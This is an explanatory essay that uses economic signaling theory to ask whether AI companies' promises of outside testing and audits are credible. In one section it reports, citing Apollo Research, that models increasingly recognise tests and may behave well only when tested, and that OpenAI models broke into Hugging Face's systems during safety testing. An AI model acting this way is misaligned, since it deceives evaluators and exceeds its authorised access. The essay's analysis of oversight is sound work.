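# Promises of Outside Testing by Frontier AI Companies: Costly Signals or Cheap Talk?

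## What a company promises when it promises outside testing

Outside testing is the assessment of an AI model, or of a company's safety practices, by people the company does not employ. Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, develop the most capable general-purpose models of the day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at models no more than a year behind the state of the art. These companies also test their own models, but outsiders can see little of how well they do it, and a company that wants to release a product has an incentive to judge it safe.

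Since 2023 the leading developers have promised several times to allow outside testing. These promises are voluntary, and a careless company can make one as easily as a careful company can, so people disagree about what they can infer about a company from such a promise. The wording matters a great deal, because "outside testing" can mean a few days with a finished model or months inside the company.

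### Three kinds of external testing

Until recently, external testing often meant testing the finished model shortly before its release. The company gives outside specialists a near-final version, typically through an API, which lets other people's software send requests to the model. The specialists then test whether the model can, for instance, help an amateur make a pathogen or break into a computer network. They report to the company, which can fix what they found. Government testers in Britain and the United States work this way, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. But some of the testers interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* in July 2026 had days for testing when they used to have weeks. Testers often shared one connection with others and quickly hit its usage caps.

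More time would not solve everything. The evaluation organization Apollo Research gives three reasons why testing the final version is not enough in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself, such as whether the company's monitoring covers everywhere the model runs. Models have also become better at recognizing tests, so good behavior in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. Apollo's example is an incident from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during safety testing. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

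Apollo's remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor to whom the company gives continuing access like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says such evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to staff. Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a middle course of tests at intervals, held when a model in training outperforms the best existing one, when a company gives a released model new tools, or when outside research makes new abilities possible.

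An audit of whether a company follows its own safety rules examines the company rather than the model. Many developers have published a safety framework, which sets out the catastrophic risks the company watches for and how it will keep them acceptable. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, counted twelve companies with one by May 2025. A reviewer might turn the framework into a checklist of controls and then look for each control in internal reports, staff interviews and monitoring systems. Homewood and colleagues treat the quality of the framework as a separate question, so a company that fully follows a weak framework can pass. Vague rules also make compliance hard to judge. OpenAI described the risk thresholds in its first framework, in 2023, as "speculative", and a reviewer can hardly find a company in breach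 of a threshold that the company is still revising.

In practice, the work of evaluators and auditors overlaps. Anthropic expects its embedded evaluators to check that the company is keeping its safety commitments, which is auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures the properties of a model or a company, from verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true. Their "frontier AI audit" does both, with deep access to information the company does not publish.

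### Who does the testing, and who hears the promise

The testers come from nonprofits, government institutes and commercial firms. METR, a nonprofit, has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. The government testers are AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees particular value in outside testers for classified subjects, where a company may lack the data or the expertise. Government institutes are well placed to supply both. Commercial firms are the newest testers. Accenture, a consultancy, is to evaluate Anthropic's models through its AI business, Faculty, and Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation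 capacity over five years.

No single group has every skill the job needs. Homewood and colleagues rate specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo high on knowledge of AI and low on experience of compliance reviews. They rate the big accounting firms the opposite way, and suggest a company could hire one of each.

All the private testers also depend on the companies they test. An accounting firm wants to keep a large client, and a nonprofit needs the company's permission to see an unreleased model. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side."

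The promise has a wider audience than the test reports. Customers want to know whether they can build on a model without examining it themselves, which few of them could do. Investors and insurers want to know how likely a costly accident is; Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers exclude harms from AI altogether. Regulators have to decide whether voluntary arrangements are enough or they need a law. A researcher weighing a job offer may care how the company behaves when safety and a launch date conflict, but cannot observe that from outside. Current employees who work on something unrelated often cannot see it either.

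Promises of outside testing also reach a company's competitors. According to Homewood and colleagues, some companies define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already released, so evidence about a competitor's precautions is relevant to their own decisions. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, urges companies to announce good practices as well as adopt them, partly to get credit and partly to encourage others to follow.

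### The five terms of a promise

Homewood and colleagues divide a compliance review into six practical questions. Five of them apply to any promise of outside testing: who tests, what access the testers get, when they test, who decides what the public learns, and what happens after a bad result. A company that answers all five has told its audience what to expect. If a company leaves a question open, it can settle it later in its own favor.

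A promise that names the outside tester is worth more than one that only describes it, because anyone can ask a named organization whether the company has contacted it. The tester's independence also matters. In September 2026, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make such evaluations credible. Under its conditions, frontier companies may not own or govern the evaluator, they should have no other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on the findings.

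The access a company gives outside testers can range from the product any customer can buy, to a private connection to an unreleased model, to training records, internal systems and conversations with staff. The signatories ask for the most extensive access, that of the company's own "highly privileged employees". Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest the auditor can rule out significant deception. In January 2026 they judged the upper two levels not yet feasible, so for now even a generous promise of access leaves the auditor trusting the company on some points.

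The timing of outside testing includes both the stage of development at which it happens and the number of days it lasts. A company can arrange reviews on a fixed schedule, tie them to events such as a new release, or hold them ad hoc. Under an ad hoc arrangement, the company decides when to hold a review and may never hold one.

Homewood and colleagues list options for publication that range from no disclosure, to acknowledging that a review took place, to releasing a summary, to releasing a detailed report with the follow-up actions. Much depends on who controls what is published. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR's right to disclose this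 at least lets readers know where the gaps are. The open letter goes further and would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

A company may promise that, after a bad result, it will delay nothing, delay certain actions until it has fixed key failings, or delay them until it complies in every area. Homewood and colleagues class the promise to delay nothing as the "minimalist" option. The response to a bad result is also easy to overlook. The five conditions in the open letter are detailed on access and independence, but none requires a company to hold back a model because of what an evaluator finds. Twelve days later, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on actual decisions.

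### The promises of July 2023 and May 2024

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. Most of the companies already ran internal red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. According to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, this was the first time they had all agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release. White House officials called the commitments a "bridge to regulation".

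The second set came in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, among them Zhipu of China, Mistral of France and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others joined by February 2025. Measured against the five terms, the two sets of clauses on outside testing look like this:

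| Term | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | "independent domain experts", unnamed | third-party evaluators or governments, unnamed |
| Access | blank | blank |
| When | for major public releases; no minimum time | before deployment and, "as appropriate", during training; no minimum time |
| Who decides what is published | the company | the company |
| After a bad result | blank | no deployment if the company judges the risk above its own thresholds |

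The testing clause in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) opens with a firm commitment to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". The companies then undertook to design a testing regime "drawing on independent domain experts", but a company could satisfy that wording by hiring a few consultants to advise its own staff. Where the commitments concern particular models, they cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which at the time meant stronger than GPT-4, Claude 2 and their peers. A company could therefore skip outside testing for a model just short of the best on the market. It could also skip it for a model kept for internal use, since the clause applies to public releases.

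The seven companies promised more about publication. They agreed to publish a report on each significant new model within scope, including the safety evaluations they had conducted and the results of adversarial testing. They would disclose findings on dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", but each company would decide for itself what was responsible. The companies did not give the outside experts the right to publish anything, or promise to delay or change a model if the experts found something alarming.

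The Seoul commitments, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, cover more of a model's life, but their testing obligations are weaker. The signatories reaffirmed external red-teaming as a current best practice, but in the main clause on risk assessment they agreed only that assessments should "consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". Considering results is a weaker duty than obtaining them, and "as appropriate" weakens it further. Under a later clause, each company agrees to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing its risks and its adherence to its own framework, so a company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so. The signatories also promised public transparency, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to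 the public benefit.

On the fifth term, Seoul added a commitment that each company would set thresholds for intolerable risk, publish them in a safety framework, and in the extreme "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. This is a serious undertaking on paper, and it gave later compliance reviewers something to check. But the company sets the thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and assesses whether a model has crossed them. An outside tester's bad result therefore does not stop development or deployment unless the company agrees with it.

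Companies could easily have specified the details their promises left out. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, proposed that before a training run each company say which outside bodies it has contracted to test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks or months. Anyone could then compare the plan with what happened. Instead, companies mostly settled the details in private. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that developers who let assessors see non-public information typically did so under one-off contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that the developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. In September 2026, frontier companies pledged to give outside evaluators employee-like access, which adds an entry to the row of the table that both earlier agreements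 had left empty.

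## When a promise is informative: the economics of signals and commitments

Outsiders cannot see how carefully an AI company works, but they can hear what it promises. In economics, a signal is an action or statement from which others infer something they cannot observe. Much of the theory began with hiring, where an employer has to choose among applicants before seeing them work. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed how an employer could learn about applicants from their education even if it taught them nothing useful.

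In Spence's example, each applicant in one group produces goods worth 1, and each applicant in the other produces goods worth 2. Reaching education level y costs y in the first group and y/2 in the second. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a certain level and 1 to everyone else. If the level is 1.5, reaching it would cost a less productive applicant 1.5 and raise their wage by only 1, so they choose not to. A more productive applicant can reach it for 0.75, so they do and gain 0.25 overall. The employer then finds that the educated workers are more productive and keeps paying them more. Any level between 1 and 2 has the same effect.

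Economists call this a separating outcome because the two types act differently, so an observer can tell them apart. It requires education to cost productive applicants less than unproductive ones. If it cost everyone the same, all applicants would respond to the wage offer in the same way and the employer would learn nothing. Spence showed that this second case, called a pooling outcome, can be expensive, since everyone may pay for education only because employers would assume that anyone without it was unproductive.

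### A promise with numbers

The same reasoning applies to a promise of outside testing. Suppose half of AI companies are careful and half are careless, and only the company itself knows which it is. A reputation for care is worth B = 100 to either kind, in customers, investment and regulators' goodwill. A company can promise to have outsiders test each new model, and to hold the model back if they find a serious problem.

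Each test costs k = 5. The probability q that it finds a serious problem is 0.1 at a careful company and 0.6 at a careless one. Holding the model back costs D = 200 in lost sales. The company might release the model anyway, however, so let v be the probability that it really does hold the model back after a bad result. The expected cost of making the promise is then

k + qvD.

If the company is certain to hold the model back (v = 1), the promise costs a careful company 5 + 0.1 × 200 = 25 and a careless one 5 + 0.6 × 200 = 125. The reputation it earns is worth 100, so the careful company gains 75 by promising, while the careless company would lose 25 and therefore makes no promise. Outsiders can then tell the two apart. The promise is a costly signal, meaning one that is too expensive for careless companies to imitate.

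Now suppose everyone knows that the company would hold the model back only half the time. The promise then costs the careful company 15 and the careless one 65. If outsiders took every such promise as proof of care, a careless company would gain 35 by making it, so the promise no longer separates the two. The careless company's cost, 5 + 120v, reaches 100 when v = 95/120, or about 0.79. Below that threshold, some careless companies will imitate the careful ones.

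The promise becomes less informative gradually as v falls. Suppose outsiders reward a promise in proportion to the chance that the company making it is careful, and give silent companies nothing. At v = 0.5, the promise costs a careless company 65, so careless companies keep joining until the reward falls to 65. By then about 54 percent of them have joined, and 65 percent of the companies making the promise are careful. If v is 0.375 or less, the promise costs a careless company at most 50, so every company makes it, and outsiders are left with the even odds they started with.

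| Chance that the company holds the model back (v) | Cost to a careful company | Cost to a careless company | Chance that a company making the promise is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 125 | 100% |
| 0.79 | 21 | 100 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 65 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 10 | 35 | 50% |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 50% |

When v = 0, the only cost is the test fee, which is the same for careful and careless companies. Raising the fee would not help, because both would pay 90 for a reputation worth 100 and neither would pay 110. To distinguish them, the promise must cost careless companies more than careful ones, and in this example only the consequence of a bad result creates that difference.

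A high fee can help separate the companies once their other costs differ. At v = 0.5, a fee of 60 brings the totals to 70 and 120, which separates the companies again. But the careful company now pays 70 to set itself apart, when a firmer promise would have done so for 25. Spence noticed the same waste in education, where raising the required level from 1.1 to 1.9 sorts the applicants no better and only costs the productive ones more.

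A consequence can also be too severe. If holding a model back cost more than 950, even a careful company would decline to promise it, because a 10 percent chance of that loss would outweigh the benefit. In a similar example from Spence, applicants can buy only one unit of education or three. One unit doesn't distinguish the productive applicants, and three cost them too much, so nobody buys any. A signal works only if it costs the two types different amounts and is available at a suitable price.

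Careful companies do not always gain from a system of signals. If 80 percent of companies were careful and none made promises, outsiders would value each at 80. With an informative promise, a careful company is valued at 100 but the promise costs it 25, leaving it with 75. It would be better off if no company made such promises, but once others do, it would do worse by staying silent. A careful company in an industry with a good reputation could therefore have an honest reason to resist strict commitments, so its reluctance is not proof of carelessness.

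### When free talk informs

Making a promise is often free. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) use the term for messages that are free to send, bind no one and cannot be verified. They argue that such messages can still be informative, though some economists regard them as worthless. In their main example, a worker, Sally, knows her own ability, and an employer, Rayco, has a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill. Sally would be bored in the undemanding job if she is able and overwhelmed in the demanding one if she is not, so she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can believe what she says about her ability.

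Farrell and Rabin then suppose instead that the demanding job pays better and Rayco cannot easily monitor the work, so Sally wants the job whatever her ability. She would claim to be able in either case, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim. A company that tells the public it takes safety seriously is in the same position, since a careless company wants that reputation as much as a careful one does. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) similarly concludes that AI companies' statements of commitment to ethical principles signal good intentions only if the companies that make them also tend to behave well.

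Sobel and Crawford (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that when two parties' interests partly agree, the informed party can still communicate, but only coarsely, by reporting which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the proof, and the theorem still holds.

Suppose a company privately tells a government tester how risky its new model is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every level equally likely. The tester matches the amount of scrutiny to the risk. The company also wants scrutiny to rise with risk, but always wants 0.1 less than the tester does. The tester can't rely on exact figures from the company, because if it believed them, the company would understate the risk by 0.1. The tester would learn to add 0.1 back, and the company would then understate the risk by more.

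The company can, however, credibly choose between two broad answers. If it reports only whether the risk is above or below 0.7, the tester sets scrutiny at the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.35 for "below" and 0.85 for "above". A company whose model has a risk of 0.75 would like scrutiny of 0.65. That is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so the company does best to tell the truth, because lying would reduce scrutiny by more than it wants. The ranges get broader as the two sides' interests diverge, and in this example a gap of 0.25 or more between the levels of scrutiny they want leaves the company nothing it can credibly report. A company may therefore be able to tell a tester things in private, where both want to find the worst problems, that it could not credibly tell the public.

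Promises differ from Sally's claim because they concern what the speaker will do. Farrell and Rabin give two tests. A promise is "self-signaling" if the speaker wants listeners to believe it only when it is true. It is "self-committing" if the speaker has a reason to keep it once listeners believe it. When one friend tells another "I'm off to Eatery 2" and both want to eat together, the statement passes both. A bare promise to hold back dangerous models fails both, because a careless company also wants the public to believe the promise and, once the public does, saves 200 by breaking it.

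Listeners can always ignore cheap talk, and no argument from rationality alone can show that they are wrong to. Farrell and Rabin think real people are more sensible and start from the ordinary meaning of the words, then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" When a promise of caution is cheap talk, every company has the same reason to want to be believed, so the wording cannot help a listener tell the companies apart.

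A free message can help distinguish between senders if being believed has a drawback that only some of them will accept. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, found an example in millions of online bargaining interactions. Sellers who listed an item at a multiple of $100 received offers 8 to 12 percent lower, but were 15 to 25 percent more likely to sell. Buyers took the round number as a sign that the seller would accept less to sell quickly, and patient sellers did not want to give that impression. An AI company's promise of caution would have a comparable drawback if, say, investors who believed it expected delays and offered less money.

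### Why a sincere promise can fail

A company may make a promise sincerely and still break it later. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained how this happens even if nobody's preferences change. In their example, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams and levees there. If people believed the announcement, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once the houses exist, the government will prefer protecting them to letting them flood, so they build on the flood plain anyway and the government then pays for the levees.

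Patents raise the same problem. After someone has invented a product, the public would be better off if anyone could make it, so a government deciding at that point would refuse a patent. But inventors who expected this would invent less. In both cases, people act on what they expect the government to do later. By the time the government decides, it can no longer influence those actions, so it ignores them, even though influencing them was the whole reason for the announcement.

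An AI company that makes the promise in January faces this problem if testers find something serious in June. By then, customers have signed contracts and investors have paid in, so the company already has much of the benefit of 100. Holding the model back would cost 200. Considering only what it can still change, the company does better by releasing the model. Outsiders who foresee this in January will treat v as close to zero, and the promise will earn the company nothing.

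The careful company loses too. In January it would gladly make a promise that it could not break, because it expects to pay 25 for something worth 100, but it cannot prove that it will still want to keep its promise in June. Kydland and Prescott stress that nobody in their examples is shortsighted. The problem is that nothing makes a later decision-maker consider how people had already acted because they anticipated the decision. Kydland and Prescott's remedy is a rule that removes the choice, but a company that can rewrite its safety framework whenever it likes still has that choice.

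### Tied hands and sunk costs

The idea behind this remedy is that a negotiator can gain power by giving up freedom. An army that burns the bridges behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to believe that it will fight. The economist Thomas Schelling had the idea as a graduate student, and he recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that it came from reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, though not the book itself. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, summarizes Schelling's solution as making a state's commitment credible by making it impossible, or far too costly, to go back on.

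An AI company could make it impossible by accepting a binding delay, a rule that the company cannot waive alone and that holds back a model until testing is finished or a problem is fixed. For example, a contract might require an outside body's consent before release. In the worked example, a binding delay sets v to 1.

The alternative is a penalty for breaking the promise, such as damages under a contract or the loss of customers' trust. When testers find a problem, the company compares the penalty with the 200 that a delay would cost and chooses the smaller loss. If the penalty is above 200, the company keeps its promise out of self-interest.

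A penalty can be large enough to show which companies are careful but too small to keep a dangerous model off the market. With a penalty of 160, a careless company expects the promise to cost it 5 + 0.6 × 160 = 101, so it stays silent. A careful company expects to pay 21 and makes the promise. Outsiders can then tell the two apart, but a careful company that found a serious problem would still pay the 160 and release the model.

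Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, named the two main sources of credibility: tying hands and sinking costs. A leader who ties hands arranges to suffer later for failing to follow through, typically because voters at home will punish backing down. A leader who sinks costs spends money up front, for instance by mobilizing troops, and cannot recover it whatever happens next. In Fearon's model, leaders who use either method do not bluff, and on average they do better by tying their hands. An advantage of tying hands is that leaders who keep their word never incur the penalty.

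In the worked example, the fee of 5 is a sunk cost, and it fails to separate the companies because both gain the same 100 from a good reputation. Sunk costs can separate senders who have different amounts to gain. In an international crisis, the state that cares more about the disputed territory will spend more to show it. Suppose a careless company expects an accident to destroy its reputation within a few years, so a good reputation is worth only 60 to it. A sunk cost of 70 would then deter the careless company but not the careful one, which still gains 100. Large testing budgets could be informative for this reason, but only if careless companies expect their problems to come to light.

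Fearon wrote about threats, whereas a company that promises testing is trying to reassure people. Yoder (2026) warns in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that these are different problems. States that reassure try to show that their goals are compatible with others' goals, while states that bargain by coercion exaggerate the conflict to gain leverage. The costs also differ. A successful threat costs its maker little, because the other side gives way and the maker need not carry it out. To keep a promise of testing, a company must test every model it builds, and it pays for the tests even when they find nothing.

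In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) completed Fearon's scheme by sorting costs into four kinds, based on whether the sender incurs them now or later and whether they depend on what the sender does.

| | The sender pays whatever it does | The amount depends on what the sender does |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk cost: building a test facility | Reducible cost: a deposit that the company gets back if it keeps its word |
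| Paid later | Installment cost: a testing budget for the next five years | Tied hands: a penalty for breaking the promise |

The $1 billion that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest in evaluation over five years is mostly an installment cost. Quek notes that a sender who can stop paying installments faces the same credibility problem again, and may need to tie its hands about the payments too. In Quek's experiments, sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands made a signal more credible only when the costs were high. Reducible costs did so even when low, which is a point in favor of deposits, although AI companies have so far shown little interest in them.

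CSET, a Georgetown University research center on security and technology, has applied Quek's scheme to AI, classing public commitments to test models as tied hands and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. The first classification is generous to the companies, because a public commitment ties a company's hands only if someone would notice a breach and penalize the company for it. If the wording is so vague that nobody could prove a breach, the penalty is close to zero.

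A damaged reputation can be part of the penalty for breaking a promise. Spence left reputation out of his model because job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. The large AI companies release models several times a year and make new promises almost as often, so a company that breaks one promise risks losing the benefit of the next.

### When silence becomes bad news

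Models of cheap talk and costly signals both assume that outsiders cannot check a company's claims directly. An outside test report is different because the company can withhold it but cannot fake it if the tester is honest. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) traces the study of such evidence to separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Their best-known result is unraveling, in which outsiders come to read a company's silence as bad news once better companies have disclosed.

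In a simple example, four companies each have a test report, and outsiders who read the reports would value the companies at 90, 70, 40 and 10. If no company publishes, outsiders can only value each one at the average, 52.5, so the company worth 90 gains by publishing. The other three then average 40, so the company worth 70 publishes too. The remaining two average 25, so the company worth 40 publishes as well. Outsiders now know that the last silent company is the worst, so they can value all four correctly even though none was required to publish.

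If unraveling always ran to completion, regulators would only need to make sure that test reports were honest, because companies would publish them out of self-interest. In practice, it can stop while some companies are still withholding results, and small changes to the example show why.

Publishing may be costly, for instance because a report reveals commercial secrets. Suppose it costs each company 20. The companies worth 90 and 70 still publish. The company worth 40 stays silent, because it would end up with 20 if it published and gets 25 by staying silent alongside the worst company. Outsiders can then no longer distinguish a mediocre company from a bad one.

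Outsiders may also be unsure whether a report exists. Suppose there is an even chance that each company has never had its model tested, whatever the model's quality. A silent company might then be hiding a bad report or have none, and outsiders who weigh both possibilities will value it at about 43. The company worth 40 now does better by hiding its report, because outsiders can't distinguish it from the companies that have nothing to publish. Here a promise of testing can be useful even without a promise to publish. If a company has announced that a named tester will examine a particular model by a particular date, it can no longer pretend that there was nothing to report.

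Unraveling also requires someone to keep track of which reports should have appeared. Customers who never look for the reports will not think less of a company that fails to publish them. The best company then has less reason to publish, and unraveling may never begin.

### Where the example is too simple

The worked example assumes that each company knows whether it is careful. Some careless companies surely believe that they are careful, since the people who run a company have reason to think well of its work. Suppose one careless company in five makes this mistake. Such a company expects the promise to cost it 25, and makes it in good faith. Even with v = 1, only 83 percent of the companies making the promise would then be careful, because the promise shows only that a company believes it is careful.

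Companies and their incentives also change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes two such changes in discussing how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. In a "type shift", the sender changes. New leaders may take over, or the same leaders may want different things, so a signal that was honest when sent becomes out of date. In a "power shift", the stakes change, so costs that look large today seem trivial beside what the sender could later gain. AI companies face both on a smaller scale. For example, a penalty of 250 is enough to enforce a delay that costs 200, but not if the next model is worth ten times as much and a delay costs 2,000. A delay also costs a company more if its competitors do not wait.

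Tests also miss problems. Suppose testers detect only half as many serious problems as in the original example. At v = 1, the promise then costs a careful company 15 and a careless one 65, the same as if the company used the original test but ignored half the bad results. The expected cost depends on the product of q and v, so halving either one weakens the signal equally.

The quality of the test also depends partly on the company. A careful company might give testers access to its internal systems, and they find a serious problem 40 percent of the time. A careless one might give them three days with the finished model, and they find one 10 percent of the time. If both companies hold the model back after any bad result, the promise costs the careful company 85 and the careless company 25. A promise of "outside testing" that doesn't specify how much access testers get therefore attracts careless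 companies more than careful ones.

Finally, the value of a reputation for care depends on the audience, because audiences differ in what they know and want. An expert who can judge a company's safety work directly has little need for a signal, while a customer who cannot may depend on it entirely. Kurlat and Scheuer, in *Signaling to Experts*, extend Spence's model to this situation, with employers who vary in how well they can assess a worker themselves. Rosenstock adds that the same signal may mean different things to a company's staff, competitors and regulators.

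A promise can be more credible when more than one audience hears it. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) studied a speaker who says the same thing to two listeners at once. Suppose an AI company gains 100 if regulators believe it will delay risky models, but loses if investors believe it too. A careful company would lose 30, and a careless one would lose 130 because it depends more on quick launches. In private, either company would promise regulators caution and investors speed, so neither audience would have reason to believe it. In public, each company has to choose one message. Promising caution would leave the careful company with a net gain of 70 and the careless one with a net loss of 30, so only the careful company would make the promise, even though it costs nothing to make. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. They also describe the opposite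 case, subversion, in which a speaker who could be honest with one audience in private cannot be honest in public because the other audience is listening.

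## Three views of what these promises are worth

Observers disagree about which part of this theory describes the AI companies' promises. Some regard the promises as costly signals that competitors then copy. Others regard them as cheap talk, which companies use to win goodwill or put off regulation. A third group thinks a promise of outside testing becomes credible only when someone other than the company can enforce it. The views overlap, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds two of them.

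### A costly signal that competitors copy

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition between AI companies can spread good practices, in what he calls the "Race to the Top". One company shows that a responsible practice is workable and gains something its competitors want, so they adopt the practice to keep up. He accepts that the familiar race to the bottom is also real. In that race, a company that takes precautions loses time and money while its competitors skip them, and eventually it skips them too.

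His main example is hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and Amodei says many of them joined because of some responsible practice, X. When candidates accept, he asks them to tell the companies they rejected that they "chose Anthropic because of X". Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in X. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei thinks people underestimate these choices because nobody coordinates them.

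The mechanism works even on competitors who care nothing about safety, because a company that keeps losing good researchers may find it cheaper to adopt X than to pay them more. Researchers are also hard to mislead, since many have friends at several AI companies and can ask how things are really done. Amodei adds that the leading company does the most to raise the others' standards. He concedes that this creates a tension, because a company that stays in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

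The argument works only for practices that cost careless companies more than careful ones, because otherwise a careless company could advertise the same practice. CSET examined two candidates in a 2023 report that Helen Toner co-wrote while she sat on OpenAI's board. One was the "system card" that OpenAI published with GPT-4, a document describing the model's risks and what the company had done about them. The other was Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a product of similar ability.

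CSET considered the delay the more successful signal. By waiting, Anthropic gave up possible revenue, which CSET classed as an installment cost. A delay is informative because a company in a hurry to capture the market would lose more by waiting. Amodei has since said the decision lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*.

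Researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4's risks thought well of the system card, but it did less to persuade a wider audience that OpenAI was committed to safety. CSET attributes this to OpenAI's other actions, which overshadowed the card. Four months earlier, the company had released ChatGPT as a low-key "research preview" without publishing similar tests, presumably because customers were already using the underlying model. ChatGPT's success alarmed competitors, and Google created a "green lane" to speed products through its internal reviews. A careful document was unlikely to change how people who had watched this rush begin saw OpenAI. A promise of outside testing faces the same difficulty if the company's launches suggest that it isn't committed to safety.

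Brundage and colleagues argue for outside testing in particular. They say that markets for frontier AI are prone to adverse selection, in which good suppliers earn no more than bad ones because buyers cannot judge quality. Careful developers spend more on safety, while less cautious ones "can make similar claims at lower expense".

In the worked example, customers who cannot tell the companies apart value each at 50. A company that spends 60 on real precautions then loses 10, while one that spends nothing keeps the full 50. If a credible audit reveals which companies are careful, the careful company earns 100 and keeps 40 after its costs, while the careless one earns nothing, so taking precautions becomes the more profitable choice.

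Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help companies win contracts, especially from governments and regulated industries, which would lead more companies to take part over time. But they warn that as long as only some companies take part, the responsible ones bear costs that the others avoid.

Competitors may also respond because a credible promise makes them less afraid of falling behind. Brundage points out in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that it is easier to be cautious when you know that others are too. A company that expects its competitors to neglect safety has a reason to do the same, and evidence that they are careful would weaken that reason.

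Amodei's account of hiring is plausible, but he does not specify what competitors copy. Rosenstock calls the ease with which a company can send a signal without doing what it implies "fakeability". In the worked example, a careless company can match the outside test cheaply, and only the delay is expensive. If candidates ask only whether a company has outside testers, a careless company will copy the test and leave out the delay. Amodei names no practice or competitor, so a reader cannot check whether other companies adopted a practice or only began to talk about it.

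Restraint is also harder to interpret than CSET's example suggests. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected organizations, citing the security risks of its hacking abilities. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reported that some skeptics wondered whether the company simply could not handle more demand. Anthropic has said its only motive was safety. The motive matters because a company short of computing capacity gives up little by restricting a product, and even a careless company would do so in that position.

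Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further and accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", as Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) reports. If customers are drawn to a model that sounds dangerous, restricting it might be profitable. Altman is not a neutral judge, since the two companies were competing for business customers and investors. But outsiders can't easily rule out his accusation, because a careful company, an overstretched one and one that is good at publicity could all restrict a model.

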